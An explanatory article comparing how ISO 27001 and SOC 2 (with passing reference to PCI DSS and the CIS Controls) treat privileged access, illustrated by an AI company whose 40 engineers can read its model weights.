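# Privileged access requirements in ISO 27001, SOC 2, CIS Controls and PCI DSS

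## Privileged access and the four frameworks

Privileged access means rights on a computer system that ordinary users do not have, such as changing the system's configuration, granting access to other people or reading protected data stores directly. One person with such rights can undo many of an organisation's other defences, so information security frameworks usually contain rules about them. Four widely used frameworks are ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the CIS Controls and PCI DSS.

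AI companies cite audit results to reassure customers. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 examination, ISO certificates and PCI DSS compliance alongside a badge for a self-assessment, and Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products. These companies also hold model weights, which most firms do not. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. An outsider who hears of a passed audit may therefore want to know who can reach the weights at any moment, and how much the audit bears on that.

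### Users and administrators

An ordinary user of an AI service works only through the application, where they can send questions, read the answers, see their own files and change their own password. An administrator can bypass the application. Depending on their rights, they can open the database or storage directly, create accounts, expand the rights of existing accounts, and switch off the logs that would record these actions.

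An AI company might let 40 engineers read the storage that holds its model weights. Some train the models, some load the weights onto the servers that run the models for customers, and a few were given access for a project two years ago and still have it. Most would not call themselves administrators, but their access is privileged. Anyone who can read the weight files can usually copy them, and so take the model itself, whereas customers only receive its answers.

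The figure of 40 leaves out some people who could quickly gain access to the storage. An administrator who can grant access may not be on the list but can add themselves to it.

### Standing access and ways to limit it

All 40 engineers in the example have standing access, which means their accounts hold the right even when they aren't using it. If each engineer works with the storage for three hours a week, they use the right for 120 of the 6,720 weekly account-hours (40 accounts times 168 hours). During the other 6,600, the company gets no benefit from the right, but anyone who gets hold of an account can still use it.

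A thief who tricks an engineer out of a login can use it while the engineer is asleep and few colleagues are watching. A bribed employee can copy files with their own login, and the copying may look much like normal work in the logs. An engineer who runs the wrong script can accidentally delete the files or copy them to a place that outsiders can read. The risk depends on how many people hold access as well as the hours when it works. If each login had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 33% with the current 40 holders and about 5% with five. The 1% is invented, but any small figure would show a similar pattern.

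With temporary elevation, also called just-in-time access, the company grants privileged rights for one task and a limited time, so staff don't hold them between tasks. An engineer who has to repair a damaged file of weights requests read access, gives the reason, has the right for perhaps four hours and then returns to an ordinary account. On many nights nobody would hold the right at all. A thief with the engineer's login can make the same request and will get in if the system grants every request automatically, but the request leaves a record and the access expires.

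An access review is a periodic check that each person still needs their rights and still has authority to hold them. If a manager reviews a list of 40 people and removes six who have changed teams, the other 34 keep standing access until the next review. How long a wrong entry can last depends on the interval between reviews. With quarterly reviews, an engineer who changes teams the day after a review may keep the right for about three months, unless another procedure catches it. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) describes quarterly reviews at a non-profit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR divides access to its systems into several roles, including administrator, user and no access, and reviews every quarter which role each person has.

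Multi-party approval means that one person alone cannot grant or use a given right. If the storage required it, the bribed engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. It can delay repairs, since somebody else has to be awake when the service fails at night. A company can combine these measures, for example by letting the 40 engineers request temporary elevation, having a second engineer approve each request, and reviewing every quarter who may ask. The review would then cover everyone who can apply for access, even though only two people, or none, might hold it at a given moment.

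### Who publishes the frameworks and whom they bind

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation handles risks to its information. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain it jointly. The IEC (2022) describes its requirements as generic and meant for organisations of any type or size. The standard does not require certification, but laws or contracts in some industries do. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, a page from a firm that issues the certificates, describes a three-year certification cycle with an audit each year.

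SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and is for service organisations, such as cloud providers, that handle other firms' data. The pressure to have a report usually comes from those firms, and many companies seek one to satisfy a contract, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. In the report, the company describes its system and controls, and a licensed accountant gives an opinion on them.

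PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us* page, the card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants) decide who has to comply and who has to prove it. The Council publishes the standard but does not enforce it. The proof is an Attestation of Compliance, a form that records the organisation's compliance status.

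The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes the CIS Controls, a list of 18 groups of recommended defences. CIS calls them a "must-do, do-first" starting point, not a replacement for any regulatory scheme. Few organisations are directly required to follow them. Among the laws CIS lists, Nevada's requires state data collectors to follow either the Controls or a framework from the US standards agency NIST when they handle residents' personal information. Ohio, Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas instead give companies that adopt a recognised framework some protection in lawsuits after a data breach. A company that follows the Controls normally ends up with a self-assessment. A free web tool from CIS lets staff record what they have documented, put in place and automated for each control, and export the results as charts.

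### Certification, attestation and self-assessment

The documents differ first in who vouches for them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard of definitions, distinguishes three parties. The first party is the organisation under assessment or the provider of the product. A second party, such as a customer, has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The standard defines an attestation as a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met. A third party's attestation about a product, system or organisation is called certification, and a first party's attestation is called a declaration. A self-assessment is a declaration if the company publishes the result as a claim.

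If the AI company's head of security checks the list of 40 engineers against company policy and signs a statement that it complies, that statement is a first-party declaration. The check is still first-party if the company hires a consultant to do it, because the company controls the consultant. If a large customer sends its own auditors, the check is second-party, and ISO/IEC have no special term for the resulting statement. Only an assessor who is independent of the company and does not use its services can certify compliance.

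An ISO 27001 certificate fits the definition of certification, but ISO writes the standard and does not issue certificates. Separate certification bodies, most of them private, do the audits. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that these bodies issue the certificate under their own name and logo. Describing a company as "certified by ISO" is therefore a common mistake.

Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an examination under their profession's attestation standards that ends in a signed opinion. The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification, partly because the examinations differ too much. A company can choose to have an accountant examine security alone, or any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and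 privacy, and calling the result a certification would imply that all companies had done the same things. The distinction is less clear under ISO/IEC's definitions, since the accountant is also an independent third party who measures controls against published criteria. For a reader, the more useful difference is probably that a certificate records that an organisation met a standard within a stated scope, while a SOC 2 report describes the controls and states the conditions on the accountant's opinion.

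METR's report is an example of those conditions. The accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. The opinion covers only their design on that date. It assumes that the controls operated effectively and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own, which the accountants did not examine. The firm restricted the report's use to METR, its current and prospective users and business partners, those parties' advisers, and regulators who know enough to interpret it. METR has nevertheless put the report on its website, while many companies release theirs only on request.

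In PCI DSS, "attestation" can refer to either kind of check. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is an Attestation of Compliance?* (2012) explains that the form can follow a Report on Compliance, which sets out a full assessment, or a self-assessment questionnaire. Among small software firms, 911 Software's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* names an outside assessor, Certify Audit Services, while Gracesoft's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance* (2026) rests on a questionnaire, as its title indicates. A customer told only that a supplier "has an attestation" cannot tell which kind of check was done.

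Staff who complete a self-assessment often know the systems better than a visiting auditor would, and they have no reason to hide a weakness if the only purpose is to find out what to repair. But nobody independent has checked their answers. A company that wants an outside assessment of its work on the CIS Controls can hire a firm accredited under a scheme that CIS runs with the industry body CREST.

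Each framework has some way of checking outside assessors. For ISO certificates, an accreditation body confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO recommends looking for accreditation but does not make it compulsory. The PCI Security Standards Council qualifies and lists assessors, as its *At a Glance Role of the PCI SSC* (2021) explains. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports need a state licence and must undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work.

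These checks can fail. Pawlicki describes allegations that some software vendors promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports, which accountants then signed without having done an examination. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against one compliance vendor. Pawlicki and her interviewer both stress that most reports come from proper work. Even a sound statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, according to ISO/IEC.

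### Three views of who should write the rules

The frameworks also differ in who decides how a company handles privileged access. ISO 27001 most clearly leaves the organisation to set its own rules according to its risks. The AI company would work out what could happen to its weights, decide whether 40 engineers is an acceptable number and how often to review the list, and be ready to justify those decisions to an auditor. SOC 2 is similar, since the accountant examines controls that the company has chosen and described.

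Others hold that an outside body should set minimum rules that apply whatever the organisation thinks of its own risk. The company could exceed those rules for its 40 engineers, but could not use its own risk assessment to justify doing less. PCI DSS and the CIS Controls take this approach, although only PCI DSS has card brands and banks to enforce it. In 2016, when there were 20 CIS Controls, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, called them "a minimum level of security – a floor" for any organisation that holds personal information.

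The third view is that model weights need their own rules, because the general frameworks cover all kinds of information and PCI DSS covers card data. Rules for weights would start with the storage in the example and specify how many people may read it, whether any of them may have standing access, and whether one engineer should be able to copy the weights alone.

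## ISO 27001: the organisation's own risk assessment sets the rules

The same restriction on administrators can have very different effects at a hospital and an AI company. If nobody at the hospital has standing access to the patient records system, a repair at night may have to wait for approval, which keeps patients waiting too. The same rule for the storage that holds an AI company's model weights might delay an engineer by ten minutes. Supporters of ISO 27001's approach conclude that each organisation should set its own rules, because an outside body cannot know these effects.

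ISO and IEC sell the text of the standard, but some national bodies publish identical editions, including the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023). According to its introduction, an organisation's objectives, processes, size and structure influence how it manages security, and all of these change over time. DQS, a certification body, considers risk management central because new threats keep exploiting new weaknesses. Nine years passed between the 2013 and 2022 editions of ISO 27001, and a list of critical assets written in 2013 would hardly have included language model weights. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur, so a company has to consider its weights once they become valuable.

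The approach also pushes managers to question access that a fixed list of requirements would allow. If a list allowed up to 50 people to read a critical store, the 40 engineers from the earlier example would pass, and nobody would have to explain why all 40 need access. Under ISO 27001, somebody has to accept the remaining risk, and may find when writing down the reasons that 25 of the engineers could do without access. This only works if managers take the exercise seriously and know enough to do it well.

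### From the scope to the Statement of Applicability

The procedure starts with the scope. Under clause 4.3, the organisation sets and documents the boundaries of its security management system. It must consider its own circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and its dependence on other organisations, such as a cloud provider that stores the weights. The risk assessment then covers only information inside those boundaries. A company could draw them around its customer-facing product and leave out its training systems, so the wording of the scope matters for certificates such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

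In the risk assessment required by clause 6.1.2, the company first decides which risks it is willing to accept. It then identifies how information in scope could leak, become corrupted or become unavailable, and names an owner for each risk. For each risk, it estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood", works out a level of risk and compares that level with the criteria it set at the start. Repeated assessments must give consistent, valid and comparable results.

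The standard does not prescribe a scale for scoring risk. Suppose the AI company scores consequences and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and accepts any result up to 8. It scores the theft of its weights through a stolen login at 5 for consequences and 3 for likelihood. The result of 15 is too high, so the company ends standing access and lets ten engineers request access for four hours at a time. It now puts the likelihood at 1, and the new result of 5 is acceptable. A second company with the same storage and the same number of engineers, 40, also scores the consequences at 5, but it puts the likelihood at 2 and accepts results up to 10. Its result is 10, so it changes nothing. An auditor could question whether a likelihood of 2 is realistic, but clause 6.1.2 sets no threshold that would make a result of 10 unacceptable.

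Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which is what the company does about risks it won't accept. The company chooses its treatment options and determines all the controls it needs to carry them out. It may design these controls itself or take them from any source. After determining its controls, it compares them with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls at the end of the standard, to make sure it has not left out any necessary ones.

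The entries in Annex A bind a company only through this comparison, even though they are worded as obligations and the annex is part of the standard proper. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a version that marks the changes between editions, shows that the 2013 text described the annex as a "comprehensive list", while the 2022 text describes it as a list of "possible" controls. Both editions add that the list is not exhaustive. The AI company could therefore adopt a control of its own, such as a rule that no engineer may copy the weights without a colleague's approval. It would have to adopt that control if its own assessment showed that it was necessary.

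The company records the outcome in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, along with the reasons for including them, whether the company has implemented each one, and the reasons for leaving out any control in Annex A. A firm that writes no software could leave out the control on secure coding, but an AI company could hardly justify leaving out the one on privileged access, since somebody has to administer its systems. Including a control does not prove that it is working, because the document can list it as necessary but not yet implemented.

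Finally, the company writes a treatment plan, and the risk owners approve it and accept whatever risk remains. Another clause requires the company to carry out the plan. A company may leave out Annex A controls if it gives reasons, but it cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which include this whole procedure.

### The controls on administrators

Five Annex A controls apply most directly to administrators. ISO 27001 covers most of them in a single sentence each, and the guidance is in a companion standard, ISO 27002. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical edition of ISO 27002, *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The table paraphrases ISO 27001 and ISO 27002.

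| Control | Requirement in ISO 27001 | Guidance in ISO 27002 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Separate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility | Decide which duties to separate, for example requesting, approving and setting up access; allow for collusion |
| 5.15 Access control | Set rules for access, based on business and security needs | Forbid access unless a rule permits it; give people only what their tasks need |
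| 5.18 Access rights | Grant, review, change and remove rights according to the organisation's own policy and rules | Get the owner's authorisation; keep a central record; consider time limits; review rights after job changes |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Restrict and manage how privileged rights are granted and used | Twelve points, including expiry, fresh authentication and temporary access |
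| 8.15 Logging | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs | Consider recording the use of privileges and the files accessed; stop users deleting logs of their own activity |

Segregation of duties is the control closest to multi-party approval. If the AI company followed the example in the guidance, an engineer who asked to read the weights could not also approve the request, and a third person or an automatic system would turn on the access. The guidance says small organisations may find this difficult and suggests monitoring, audit trails and supervision instead. The control applies to conflicting duties, and reading a file and copying it are not obviously in conflict. Even a large company could therefore separate the approval of access from its use and still let one engineer copy the weights alone once access is granted.

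Under the logging guidance, nobody, including privileged users, should have permission to delete or deactivate logs of their own activities. This addresses the problem in the previous section of administrators switching off the record of their own actions. The guidance suggests techniques such as append-only files, where systems can add entries but nobody can change old ones.

How much of this applies to the 40 engineers depends partly on what the company counts as privileged. ISO 27002 describes privileged rights as those that let someone do things typical users cannot. The engineers' access fits that description if most staff cannot read the storage. But the guidance mentions only system administrators as typically needing such rights, and the company might decide that its engineers are ordinary users of a research system. Control 8.2 would then not apply to them, though 5.15 and 5.18 still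 would.

The company could also treat its weights like source code, which has its own control. The guidance on that control says a company may give broad read access to source code inside the organisation, as long as fewer people can change it. This approach would suit weights poorly, since reading them is enough to steal them. The guidance on control 8.3, which covers restricting access to information, fits better, though the company decides which approach to follow. For sensitive information of high value, that guidance recommends considering techniques that limit who can have access, for how long and in what way, and that raise an alert when somebody attempts misuse.

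### "Shall" and "should"

The binding text of control 8.2 is one sentence: "The allocation and use of privileged access rights shall be restricted and managed." ISO 27002 has the same sentence with "should" in place of "shall". In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Annex A of ISO 27001 is derived from ISO 27002, which is listed in the bibliography. The only document that ISO 27001 incorporates into its requirements by reference is ISO/IEC 27000, which supplies its definitions.

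Unlike the company with 40 standing rights, a company that followed all twelve points of the guidance on 8.2 would grant engineers privileged rights "as needed and on an event-by-event basis". It would grant them only to people competent to use them. An engineer who had to repair a damaged file of weights would log in again or pass an extra check, and would have the right only for as long as the repair took. The engineer would use a personal identity kept for administrative tasks, and a different one for email and the web. The company would log the session, record every privilege granted, and set an expiry for each. It would also check, regularly and after every reorganisation, whether the people with privileged rights still qualified for them.

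That is close to temporary elevation, but certified companies don't have to practise it. Most of the twelve points in ISO 27002 are weaker than ordinary recommendations, because the list begins with "The following should be considered". A company that considers expiry dates, decides that they would disrupt its work and keeps permanent rights has arguably done what the guidance recommends.

Such a company also doesn't have to justify each departure in its Statement of Applicability, because that duty covers the controls in Annex A and the twelve points are not in the annex. It does have to show that it restricts and manages privileged rights in some other way, such as through a short list of holders, a manager's approval for each new one and a monthly review. If 2,000 employees could read the weights and nobody kept a list, the company would fail the control itself, whatever it thought of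 the guidance. The company also has to show that the risk owner has accepted the remaining risk.

A recommendation in ISO 27002 can become an obligation in two ways. If the company's risk assessment shows that expiry is necessary to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, the company has to include it. And if privileged rights expire after eight hours under the company's access policy, control 5.18 requires the company to remove them on that schedule. An auditor recording a failure over missing expiry dates would therefore have to base it on the assessment, the policy or the word "restricted", not on ISO 27002 alone.

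### What changed between 2013 and 2022

The wording on privileged access hardly changed between the 2013 and 2022 editions. Control A.9.2.3 in the 2013 edition required privileged rights to be "restricted and controlled", and the 2022 edition replaced "controlled" with "managed".

The change to access reviews is more substantial. The 2013 edition had a separate control for them, A.9.2.5, which required asset owners to review users' access rights at regular intervals. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the marked-up comparison for ISO 27002, still shows the heading "Review of user access rights". According to a mapping by the compliance software firm ISMS.online, ISO merged A.9.2.5 with two other controls to make 5.18. The merged control still requires reviews, but in accordance with the organisation's own policy and rules. Its binding text no longer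 includes the words "at regular intervals" or refers to asset owners.

So the explicit duty to review access rights at regular intervals became a duty to follow one's own policy. A policy with no reviews would be hard to reconcile with 5.18, which still requires companies to review access rights. But a policy under which managers review an engineer's rights only when the engineer changes jobs would probably satisfy the new wording, and would not have satisfied the old. The guidance on both 5.18 and 8.2 still recommends regular reviews. Control 5.36 requires regular reviews of whether the company complies with its policies. If the policy allows 40 engineers to keep access indefinitely, such a review could find full compliance without anyone asking whether each engineer still needs that access.

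The loss may matter little in practice, because the 2013 sentence did not define "regular" and even a review every three years would have qualified. Some consultants, such as ISMS.online in its account of control 5.18, still write that asset owners must review access rights regularly. This is sensible advice but no longer the binding wording. Hicomply (2024), another compliance firm, reports that the 2013 edition obliged organisations to review privileged rights more often than other rights and that the 2022 edition dropped this. But the more frequent reviews came from the guidance in ISO 27002, so they were only a recommendation even in 2013.

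The guidance on privileged access, meanwhile, became more demanding. According to ISMS.online, the additions include temporary access for critical work, fresh authentication before privileged work, and logs of all privileged access. The 2013 guidance already included event-by-event grants and expiry. ISO 27002 moved further towards temporary elevation, while the binding text on reviews now leaves more to the company's own policy.

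Companies had until 31 October 2025 to move from the 2013 edition to the 2022 edition, and accredited 2013 certificates had to expire or be withdrawn by then, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*. A valid accredited certificate today therefore refers to the 2022 edition.

ISO and IEC appear to have amended that edition only once by late 2026. The amendment, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), concerns climate action and is one page long, according to IEC (2024). The British edition, BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), includes the amendment and records a July 2023 correction that mainly gave the standard a new number. Related standards have changed more. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the whole family, but DQS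 notes that it does not directly affect the validity of existing ISO 27001 certificates. The Serbian standards institute's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISS, 2026) records that ISO received a proposal in July 2026 to revise ISO/IEC 27005, the guidance on managing risks. None of these changes has altered the five controls.

### No number for holders, intervals or duration

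None of the five ISO 27001 controls contains a number, so the standard does not specify how many people may hold privileged access, how often that access must be reviewed or how long temporary access may last. The guidance on 5.18 and 8.2 has no figures either. Critics can fairly object that a company may pass its audit with almost any arrangement it is prepared to defend.

Defenders reply that the company has to put its own numbers in its policy, and the auditor then holds it to them. Clause 9.2 supports this reply by requiring internal audits to check whether the management system conforms to the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's. Certification auditors, who examine samples, can ask for the same evidence. NHIMG, which publishes on identity security, similarly says the old review control required the organisation to justify its interval, show that its reviews covered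 all the access in scope, and prove that it had dealt with the findings.

An organisation's own rules can bind it quite strictly. Suppose the AI company's policy requires a review every quarter and an auditor finds no record of one for the spring. The company has failed to meet its own requirement, and clause 10.2 requires it to correct the failure, look into the causes, check whether similar failures exist, and keep evidence of what it did. If the policy had only required reviews "regularly", the auditor would have had much less basis for finding a failure.

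Specific figures, such as how often to review access, can also come from laws or contracts. The standard requires the company to identify the legal and contractual requirements on its security and to document how it meets them. If a large customer's contract requires quarterly reviews of everyone who can read its data, the company has to take that into account. But a contract about customer data would not necessarily cover the weights, and few customers have an obvious reason to ask for limits on who can access them.

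The reply's weakness is that the company writes the policy the auditor relies on. Take two companies with the same storage. One promises quarterly reviews and a four-hour limit on access, and misses a single review. The other gives all its research engineers permanent access and reviews the list once a year, on time. Only the first has a failure to explain, although the second company's weights are more exposed for most of the year. After a few audits, a security manager may therefore learn to promise less.

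The risk assessment is supposed to prevent this, since the second company has to defend its permanent access as an acceptable risk. How well that works depends on whose losses the company counts. ISO 27002's introduction describes balancing the resources a control needs against the "business impact" of an incident without it. If thieves used stolen weights to attack hospitals, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. ISO 27002 does mention harm to national security and public safety in its definition of sensitive information, and a conscientious company would count such harm. But under clause 4.2 the company decides which requirements of interested parties its management system will address, and no clause specifies how much outsiders' safety should count against the convenience of 40 engineers.

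ISO 27001 does not require a company to publish its Statement of Applicability, but if the company shares it, an outsider can see whether control 8.2 applies and has been implemented. The statement need not include how often access is reviewed or how long it lasts. Those figures would normally be in the access-control policy, which the company has to communicate to "relevant interested parties", and the company decides who is relevant.

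## SOC 2: an accountant tests the controls a company describes

A SOC 2 report includes a supplier's own description of its controls, so it gives customers more detail than an ISO 27001 certificate, which does not show how the supplier restricts privileged access.

A law firm that sends its clients' contracts to an AI company cannot easily measure the risk, since it has no way to check who holds administrator accounts there. Blanco-Best (2022), in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, testimony to a US advisory council on the AICPA's behalf, said that customers want information about the design, operation and effectiveness of a supplier's security controls. She argued that an accountant's involvement lets them trust that information more.

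Like supporters of ISO 27001's approach, the AICPA holds that no single set of controls would suit every service. Blanco-Best described security risks as unique to each organisation. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists some of the reasons, including the information a company holds, the technology it uses, its suppliers and its promises to customers. So the AICPA publishes criteria that controls have to meet, and each company chooses its controls. The accountant Colby (2023) confirms in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the AICPA's document does not define the controls.

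Accountants also have a commercial interest in SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, listed the opportunity for accountants to expand their attestation services as one of SOC 2's purposes. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but customers' need for an independent opinion doesn't by itself show that accountants are the best people to give it.

### What a report contains

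A full SOC 2 report consists of a description of the system, an assertion by management, the accountant's opinion, and the accountant's tests with their results.

The company writes the description using nine criteria published by the AICPA. The criteria, which the accounting firm BDO lists in *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (2023), cover the company's main commitments to customers, the system's people, software, infrastructure, procedures and data, and the controls that address each trust services criterion. The company must also disclose serious incidents that resulted from failed controls, and significant changes during the period. In the example of the AI company where 40 engineers can read the model weights, the company might write that a manager approves each engineer's access and that a director reviews the list every quarter.

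In its written assertion, management states that the description meets those nine criteria and that the controls were well designed and worked. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant's opinion covers the same points. The last part lists the accountant's tests of the controls and their results. For the quarterly reviews, the accountant might have inspected the records of two reviews and checked that the company removed the engineers the director had crossed off.

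That is a Type 2 report, which covers a period, commonly three to twelve months. A Type 1 report describes the system on one date. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed to achieve the company's commitments, but does not test whether they operated effectively. METR's report, described earlier, is a Type 1 report. A company that introduced quarterly access reviews in July could have a Type 1 report dated 1 August, before anyone had carried out a review.

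Even a Type 2 report may not include a test of every control. If a company reviews its administrators each January and the report covers April to September, no review falls within that period. The audit firm Schellman's *A Breakdown of the Latest SOC 2 Guidance Revisions (October 2022)* (2023) explains that the AICPA's guide covers how accountants should assess and present such cases and how the opinion may be affected. BDO's list of considerations includes how important the control is and how well it worked in the past. A customer who wants to know whether anyone has recently checked the list of administrators has to compare the review date with the period the report covers.

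The best result is an unmodified, or clean, opinion. If the accountant finds a material problem in one area, they issue a qualified opinion, meaning the controls were suitable and effective except for that problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are material and widespread. An accountant who could not get enough evidence may disclaim an opinion. A report with a clean opinion can still list exceptions, which are instances of a control not working as described, if the accountant judges that they do not undermine the conclusion.

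The shorter SOC 3 report contains an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests and results, so its readers learn much less about how the company controls its administrators.

### Five categories, one set of access criteria

The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories. Security covers protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability means that customers can use the system when they need it, and processing integrity means that the system does its work completely, accurately and on time. Confidentiality covers information the company has designated as confidential, and privacy covers only personal information.

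The AICPA allows an accountant to report on any of the five SOC 2 categories alone, although guides often describe security as the one compulsory category. The "common criteria" apply to all five categories and are also the complete criteria for security, so an accountant who reported on availability alone would still have to apply them. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria, of which 33 are common. The criteria on access are among the 33, so every SOC 2 examination includes them.

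The confidentiality category seems to fit model weights, since the AICPA's definition extends to trade secrets, intellectual property and proprietary information meant only for a company's own staff. Adding the category brings in only two more criteria, one on identifying and keeping confidential information and one on disposing of it. Neither concerns who may hold privileged access, so the accountant would still rely on the common criteria for the 40 engineers.

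### CC6.1, CC6.2 and CC6.3

Three of the common criteria deal most directly with access rights. Under each, the AICPA lists points of focus, which describe important characteristics of the criterion. The table paraphrases these criteria and the relevant points of focus from the 2020 version.

| Criterion | What the company has to do | Points of focus relevant to administrators |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect information assets with access-control software, infrastructure and system design | Keep an inventory of assets; identify and authenticate users; restrict access to data, software and "administrative authorities" |
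| CC6.2 | Register and authorise users before giving them credentials; remove credentials once authorisation ends | Get approval from the asset's owner or custodian; remove access that people no longer need; review credentials periodically |
| CC6.3 | Grant, change and remove access according to roles, responsibilities or system design, with consideration of least privilege and segregation of duties | Get the owner's approval for changes; use roles to separate incompatible functions; review roles and rules periodically |

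Least privilege means giving people only the rights their work requires. If ten of the 40 engineers never work with the weights, a company applying the principle strictly would remove their access. CC6.3 is less strict, because the company only has to consider least privilege and segregation of duties when it manages access. An accountant would expect some sign that it had done so, such as separate roles for engineers who train models and engineers who run them.

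Only the criteria are binding. The AICPA notes that some points of focus may not suit a particular company, and the accountant does not have to assess whether the company addresses each one. Access reviews appear in the points of focus but not in the text of the three criteria. CC6.2 does require a company to remove credentials when a user's authorisation ends. Periodic reviews are a common way to find cases that managers missed, and a company without them would need another way to find those cases.

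Two more criteria apply to engineers who misuse access they already have. CC6.7 requires the company to restrict the movement and removal of information to authorised users, and one of its points of focus suggests data loss prevention software, which can block or flag suspicious transfers. CC7.2 requires monitoring for anomalies, and its points of focus include unauthorised acts by authorised staff and the use of stolen logins. An engineer may be allowed to read the weights for work but not to copy them to a laptop, so a company could use these criteria to justify controls on copying, though neither requires a second person to approve a copy.

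### What changed in 2022

The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 without changing any of the criteria. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022), the revised points on access encourage companies to consider all their infrastructure and IT tools, and all types of account. These include the accounts of contractors, vendors and business partners, as well as system and service accounts, which belong to software rather than people.

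The 2020 version of the point on reviews under CC6.3 recommended looking periodically for unnecessary or inappropriate "individuals with access". The revised version, which the software firm Cloudaware reproduces in *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules*, adds examples of such individuals and also covers inappropriate system or service accounts. This addition is useful for an AI company because the servers that run its models have to load the weights, so some service account probably has standing access to the weights even if no engineer does. A director who reviewed only the names of the 40 engineers would miss that account.

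Another revised point, under CC6.2, recommends processes to disable or destroy credentials that are no longer valid, according to Cloudaware's *CC6.2-3 Prevents the Use of Credentials When No Longer Valid*. Temporary elevation would fit this well, but the company decides how long a credential stays valid and could choose the engineer's entire employment. Under CC6.3, the heading "Uses Role-Based Access Controls" was broadened to "Uses Access Control Structures", according to Cloudaware's *CC6.3 The entity authorizes, modifies, or removes access to data, software, functions*. A new point under CC6.1 recommends assessing the security of new system designs before introducing them.

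SOC 2 contains little that is specific to privileged accounts. In the 2020 version, the access criteria and their points come closest to naming them with the phrase "administrative authorities" under CC6.1. The review points in that version recommend reviews on a "periodic basis" without giving an interval, and the revised point under CC6.3 keeps the phrase. The three criteria set no time limit on access, and the 2022 revision did not change them, so SOC 2 has no binding rule on how often a company must review administrators or when their rights must expire.

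According to Open Security Architecture, the AICPA still offered the 2022 text for download on 1 November 2026. Changes are more likely in the standards that govern how accountants carry out examinations. RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* describes a proposal to revise those standards significantly, and Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives June 2029 as the proposed effective date. The proposal would not add a number to CC6.3.

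### Two ways to meet CC6.3

Suppose two AI companies each have 40 engineers who work with the model weights for about three hours a week. The first company gives all of them permanent read access and reviews the access list every quarter. The second gives none of them permanent access. Each engineer there requests access twice a week, a second engineer approves each request, and the access expires after two hours.

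| | Permanent access, quarterly review | Two-hour access, second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A manager approves once, when the engineer joins the team | A second engineer approves each request |
| Removal | When the engineer leaves the team, or at the next review if the manager forgot | Automatically, after two hours |
| Least privilege | Only people on the team have the right | Only people on the team can get the right, for two hours at a time |
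| Segregation of duties | Managers approve access and engineers use it | Engineers cannot approve their own requests |
| Periodic review | Everyone who has access | Everyone who may request or approve access |
| Account-hours with access per week | 6,720 | 160 |

Both companies address every part of CC6.3. The last row is not part of the criterion, but it matters most to a thief with a stolen login. The login works at any hour at the first company, while at the second the thief has to deceive a colleague or happen to use it during one of the engineer's two-hour periods.

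Both companies can earn a clean opinion because the accountant judges each company's controls against its own objectives. Many of the trust services criteria, including CC6.1 and CC6.3, require a company to do something "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements its system must meet to keep those commitments. The accountant decides whether the controls give reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that the company achieved its objectives. If both companies promised that only authorised staff can reach their systems, both sets of controls could be good enough, and the company whose controls go further would not get a higher grade.

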